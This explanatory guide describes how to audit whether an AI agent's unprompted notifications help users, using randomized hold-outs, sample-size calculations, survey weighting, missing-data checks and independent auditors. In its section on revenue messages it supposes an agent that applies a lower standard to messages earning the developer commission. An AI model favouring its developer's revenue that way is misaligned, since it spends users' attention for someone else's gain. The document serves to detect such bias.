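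A good log also lets an auditor rerun old decisions. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) proposes feeding recorded inputs back into the software to confirm that it makes the same choice. For an AI agent, the log would have to identify the model version, the prompt and any stored notes the agent used. A language model can answer differently on a second run, so the auditor should repeat each decision several times. If the agent sends the message about Dana's bill in only five of ten runs, chance determined whether she heard about it.

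### Withholding messages at random

The main test is a hold-out. When a non-urgent draft passes all the criteria, the software withholds it with a fixed probability, such as 20%, and the developer compares what happens after sent and withheld messages. The software has to make this random choice last, because the aim is to learn whether the messages the agent would otherwise send do any good.

The software should draw once for each matter, not once for each draft. Suppose it withholds the message about Dana's bill at 10:30, and at 11:00 the agent finds the bill again and writes a new draft. A second draw would probably let that draft through. Dana would then get the message half an hour late, and the log would wrongly count it as withheld. The software should instead block messages about the bill until the developer has measured the outcome, such as whether Dana gets a lower price within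 seven days. If she asks about her bills during that week, the agent should tell her, and the developer should still count her case as withheld.

The hold-out should leave out warnings of serious loss and any reminders or reports that the user requested. Qian and colleagues point out that a trial provides no information about situations its designers exclude, such as driving in HeartSteps. The hold-out therefore can't show whether flight warnings work, and the developer has to judge them by reviewing individual cases.

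### The effect that the test estimates

A hold-out estimates the average difference between sending and not sending, at decision points where the user was available. Let Y(1) be the outcome if the agent sends the message and Y(0) the outcome if it doesn't, with 1 for a completed task and 0 for an uncompleted one. The effect is

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] over decision points where the user was available

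Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same message. But because messages are sent or withheld at random, the developer can estimate the average of Y(1) from the sent messages and the average of Y(0) from the withheld ones.

Statisticians call this a causal excursion effect because it measures a single departure from the usual schedule, so the result depends on that schedule. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule of one message every other day with one of four a day, which may burden people so much that another message does almost nothing. A developer who finds a good effect at three messages a week can't rely on that estimate after moving to three a day. Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, add that the effect does not compare always sending with never sending.

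If every draft has the same chance of going out, the developer can subtract the average result for unsent drafts from the average for sent ones. This goes wrong when the chance varies. Suppose the software sends 90% of drafts in the evening but only 50% during the day, to reduce interruptions at work. In the table, a message raises the share of completed tasks by two percentage points at either time, but people complete far more tasks in the evening with or without a message.

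| Time | Drafts sent | Completed after sending | Drafts withheld | Completed after withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 900 | 42% | 100 | 40% |
| Day | 500 | 12% | 500 | 10% |

Users complete 31% of tasks after a sent message and 15% after a withheld one, so the effect seems to be 16 points. Most of that gap arises because the software sent more of its messages in the evening, and weighting the messages corrects for this. The software sent 70% of all drafts but 90% of evening drafts, so each evening message it sent counts 0.78 times (0.7 / 0.9) and each one it withheld counts three times (0.3 / 0.1). The weighted averages are 27% and 25%, so the correct difference is two points.

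A developer can make the estimate more precise by adjusting for things that predict the outcome, such as how often each user pays bills on time. The standard method fits the equation

outcome = prediction from the user's history + effect × (A − p)

Here A is 1 for a sent message and 0 for a withheld one, and p is the overall chance of sending, 0.7 in this example. Subtracting p, called centring, turns a sent message into +0.3 and a withheld one into −0.7. After weighting, these values add up to zero both in the evening and during the day, so a poor prediction from the user's history makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This matters because nobody has a correct model of everything that affects whether people pay their bills. If the chance of sending never changes, centring makes no difference.

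A seven-day outcome is harder to interpret because the agent may send more messages before the week is over. Lin and Qian define the effect as if it sent nothing else during that time. With one decision a day and an 80% chance of sending each day, six silent days in a row would happen about once in 16,000 cases, which is too rare to study. *Robust Estimation of Moderated Causal Excursion Odds Ratio in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Yu and Qian, 2025) lets the analyst choose what to assume about the rest of the period. For an agent, the most useful comparison is between sending now and staying silent now, with the usual schedule afterwards in both cases.

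### How many messages the test needs

Suppose users complete 20% of tasks without a message, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 22%. The usual formula for comparing two shares is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here n is the number of messages in each condition, p₀ is 0.20 and p₁ is 0.22. The value 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of finding an effect that doesn't exist, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size (its power). The test therefore needs about 6,500 messages sent and 6,500 withheld.

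Withholding half of all messages is a lot to ask of users. The developer can withhold fewer by running the test for longer.

| Share withheld | Messages withheld | Messages sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6,500 | 6,500 | 13,000 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 15,900 | 19,900 |
| 10% | 3,500 | 31,600 | 35,100 |

Withholding 20% of non-urgent messages is a good compromise, since withholding 10% would make the test three quarters longer and withhold only about 500 fewer messages in total. A developer with 10,000 users who each get two non-urgent messages a week could collect enough data in one week.

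These figures treat each message as independent, although one user receives many. If the software randomizes each matter separately, most users appear in both conditions, so lasting differences between people largely cancel out. This is why the HeartSteps team calculated that it needed only 32 participants, each with 210 decision points. But the effect may also vary between users. If its standard deviation is five percentage points, a test with 650 users and 20 messages each needs less than 10% more messages than the formula gives. Testing 13 users with 1,000 messages each would give the same total but little evidence about other users.

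If the developer assigns each user to a single condition, the required number of messages rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per user and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same user. With 20 messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each condition needs about 19,000 messages.

Comparing categories takes even more data. To detect that the effect of messages about bills is two points larger than that of shopping tips, the developer needs about 52,000 messages, four times the basic total. Lin and Qian give a formula for a related case, in which the software chooses among several kinds of message at the same moment.

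The developer should also recruit extra participants, since some may drop out. *A Text Messaging Intervention for Priming the Affective Rewards of Exercise*, a trial protocol, calculates that 89 participants are enough for 90% power but plans to recruit up to 120.

### A group that gets few messages for months

If Dana has learned to ignore her agent after a year of messages, a hold-out will show that its messages now have little effect, but not how she would have responded after a year with fewer messages. To learn that, the developer needs to randomly select a group from users who agree to take part and, over a long period, send them only urgent warnings and whatever they asked for.

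After six months or a year, the developer can compare late fees, missed appointments and satisfaction between this group and the others, counting everyone who started, including people who muted or deleted the agent. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% in the share of users who pay a late fee takes about 3,200 users in each of two equal groups. A third group that gets only the digest would show whether immediate messages add any benefit.

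All the groups receive urgent warnings, so the developer can test directly for alert fatigue. If people who receive regular messages take longer to act on a cancelled flight than people in the quiet group, the regular messages have made urgent warnings less effective. The developer would need many users to detect a difference, because few flights are cancelled in any month.

A staged launch is a good time to start an audit. Sam Altman told Ortiz that limiting dots to Pro subscribers at first would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. But people who pay for the most expensive plan differ from those who don't, so a developer can't determine the agent's effect by comparing the two groups. A company could measure the effect of the whole product by giving a random half of its subscribers access a few months before the rest.

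### A measure for each criterion

| Criterion | Measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Sent messages that match a permission in force at delivery | Any message without one |
| New and useful information | Survey answers and the hold-out effect | Users already knew, or did the same without the message |
| Cannot wait | Outcomes when chance decides between sending now and the digest | The digest works equally well |
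| Likely to be wanted | Predicted chance compared with survey answers | Users want only 40% of messages that the agent rated at 70% |
| Message budget | Hold-out effect by number of recent messages | The effect shrinks as the number rises |
| No gain to the developer needed | Messages that earn revenue compared with others | The agent sends revenue messages on weaker evidence |
| Safe on a locked screen | Reviewers' reading of sampled notifications | Private details are visible |

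The survey should be about one particular message, with choices like those in Wang and colleagues' PITCH study. Dana could answer that the message came at the right time, should have come later, or should not have come at all.

The developer must include people who muted the agent in the survey and ask them about messages they got before muting it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users still receive messages and want 60% of them, while the 200 who muted the agent wanted 15%. If 320 of the first group answer but only 20 of the second, the raw average is 57%. Weighting each group by its real size gives 51%. With 20 answers, the figure for the second group is very uncertain, so the developer should invite more people from that group. The survey is also an interruption, so the agent should save it until the user next opens a conversation.

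Reviewers can find false alarms in a sample of sent messages, but misses are much rarer among the agent's silent decision points. In the earlier example of an agent that detects 90% of needs, only two of 933 silent decision points were misses, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 500 to find one. Reviewers can find misses more efficiently by starting from late fees and missed appointments and checking whether the agent had the information to prevent them. This method overlooks chances to help that leave no record, such as an unclaimed discount, so reviewers should also sample drafts that the agent narrowly rejected.

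A developer needs to count opt-outs separately for each category, because a sudden rise in one category after an update is a clearer warning than a change in the overall rate.

Agents write more when more is happening, which makes the effect of message volume hard to measure. Dana gets many messages in a week when she travels, and may respond to most of them because they concern her trip. Because of the random draws, among users whose agents wrote ten drafts in a week, some will have received nine messages and others six. The developer can compare how these two groups respond to the next message.

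To check whether the agent favors messages that earn the developer money, the developer should compare them with ordinary messages only among drafts that just passed the threshold. Averages across all messages can mislead because some ordinary messages, such as flight warnings, are wanted by nearly everyone. Revenue messages may therefore look worse on average even if the agent treats both kinds alike. If users wanted half of the ordinary messages that just passed but only a quarter of those that earned a commission, the agent is applying a lower standard to messages that make money. An auditor can also rerun logged decisions with the commissions removed and count how many change.

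### Missing outcomes and convenient ones

Outcomes will often be missing, and the users whose outcomes are missing may be the ones the message annoyed. Suppose the software sends 1,000 messages and withholds 1,000, and users complete 220 tasks in the first group and 200 in the second. Then 100 users who received a message and didn't complete the task disconnect their accounts in irritation. If the developer drops them from the analysis, the completion rate after a message becomes 24.4%, and the apparent effect rises from 2 percentage points to 4.4.

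Zhang, Dziak and colleagues (2025) report in *Missing data in microrandomized trials* that dropping incomplete cases is still the most common approach in these trials. They suggest checking whether data are missing more often for certain people or in certain circumstances, which could indicate bias. Researchers can also fill the gaps with plausible values. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* describes a trial in which researchers did this 20 times, combined the results and tested whether the conclusions depended on the method. A developer can at least calculate the extremes. The effect is 2 points if none of the 100 missing users completed the task and 12 points if all of them did.

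Developers can also mislead themselves, or others, by choosing the outcome after they see the results. If messages have no effect and a developer tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks statistically significant. The developer should name one main outcome for each category before the test begins. Zhao recommends recording who chose the objective and whose outcomes count, and varying the definition of success as a primary part of the analysis. For messages about bills, the developer could compare the effect on app openings with the effect on the amount users pay.

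Even with a fixed outcome, the way a developer expresses the effect can change the conclusion. Suppose a message raises the task completion rate from 2% to 4% among new users and from 40% to 60% among experienced ones. A developer who wants to send new users more messages could report that the message doubles their completion rate but raises the rate by only half for experienced users. In percentage points, the gain is ten times larger for experienced users. Yu and Qian recommend reporting the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio together. The odds ratio compares the odds of completing the task with and without the message, and is slightly higher for experienced users (2.25 against 2.04).

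### Withholding help and storing records

A hold-out deprives some people of messages that would have helped them. In the test that withholds 4,000 messages, a true effect of two percentage points would leave about 80 tasks undone. This seems acceptable if each task matters about as much as Dana's $15, but not if some are missed medical appointments. The developer could exclude from the hold-out any message whose absence might cost the user more than a small sum, and deliver the withheld messages after the measurement period if they are still useful.

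Before the test, nobody knows whether the messages are useful, and several health trials found no benefit from messages that seemed sensible. Some people will still object that an agent should never keep useful information from its user for the sake of an experiment, but without the test, all users would get messages that may only waste their time. Users should be able to opt out without losing any features, and the developer should explain at sign-up that the agent will sometimes hold back a minor message.

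The log also creates a privacy risk, because it puts the most revealing details from a person's email, calendar and accounts in one place. Seewald and colleagues reduced this risk in HeartSteps by storing location only as "home", "work" or "other". They also suggest that data needed only to tailor a message can stay on the phone. Dana's log could similarly record "household bill, increase under $20" instead of the provider's name and the email.

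An auditor can't rerun a decision from a summary of it. A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for a small sample of users who have agreed to it, delete those records after a few months, and keep only summaries for everyone else. People who agree may be less concerned about privacy than other users, so the auditor should check that their messages resemble those of other users.

### Who should check the audit

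The team that gets credit for the agent's growth shouldn't be the only one to audit its messages. Analysts elsewhere in the company could run the test, but they work for the same employer, so an outsider should be able to repeat their calculations from the raw log. A simple check is to compare the share of drafts the software withheld with the share it was set to withhold. If each of 20,000 drafts has a 20% chance of being withheld, the share withheld should nearly always fall between 19.4% and 20.6%. A result outside that range suggests that a bug or a person interfered with the random selection.

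AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators access for other purposes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. An auditor of unprompted messages would need similar independence but different access, including to the code for the random draws and the company's engagement and revenue targets.

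The audit needs to be repeated for each new model, which may message users more often or make different misjudgments. Zhao recommends responding to significant changes after launch with a review, a return to the earlier version or a new trial. A developer could keep a small permanent hold-out and compare results before and after each update.

People who run open-source agents can test their own agents, but only for large effects. An agent that randomly sends or withholds each of three messages a day produces about 1,100 cases in a year. If the baseline task completion rate is 20%, that is enough to detect a rise of about seven percentage points with 80% power, but not a rise of two.

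Published tests of proactive assistants have mostly taken other forms. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* uses simulated users, and Wang and colleagues had people judge messages for conversations that were already over. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. That check can prevent harmful actions, but it doesn't measure how many of a dot's messages help their recipients. A company could publish that measurement without revealing anyone's data or its code. For each category of message, it would need to report the hold-out effect and its margin of error, the share of messages that users wanted, the monthly opt-out rate, and the number of people each figure is based on.
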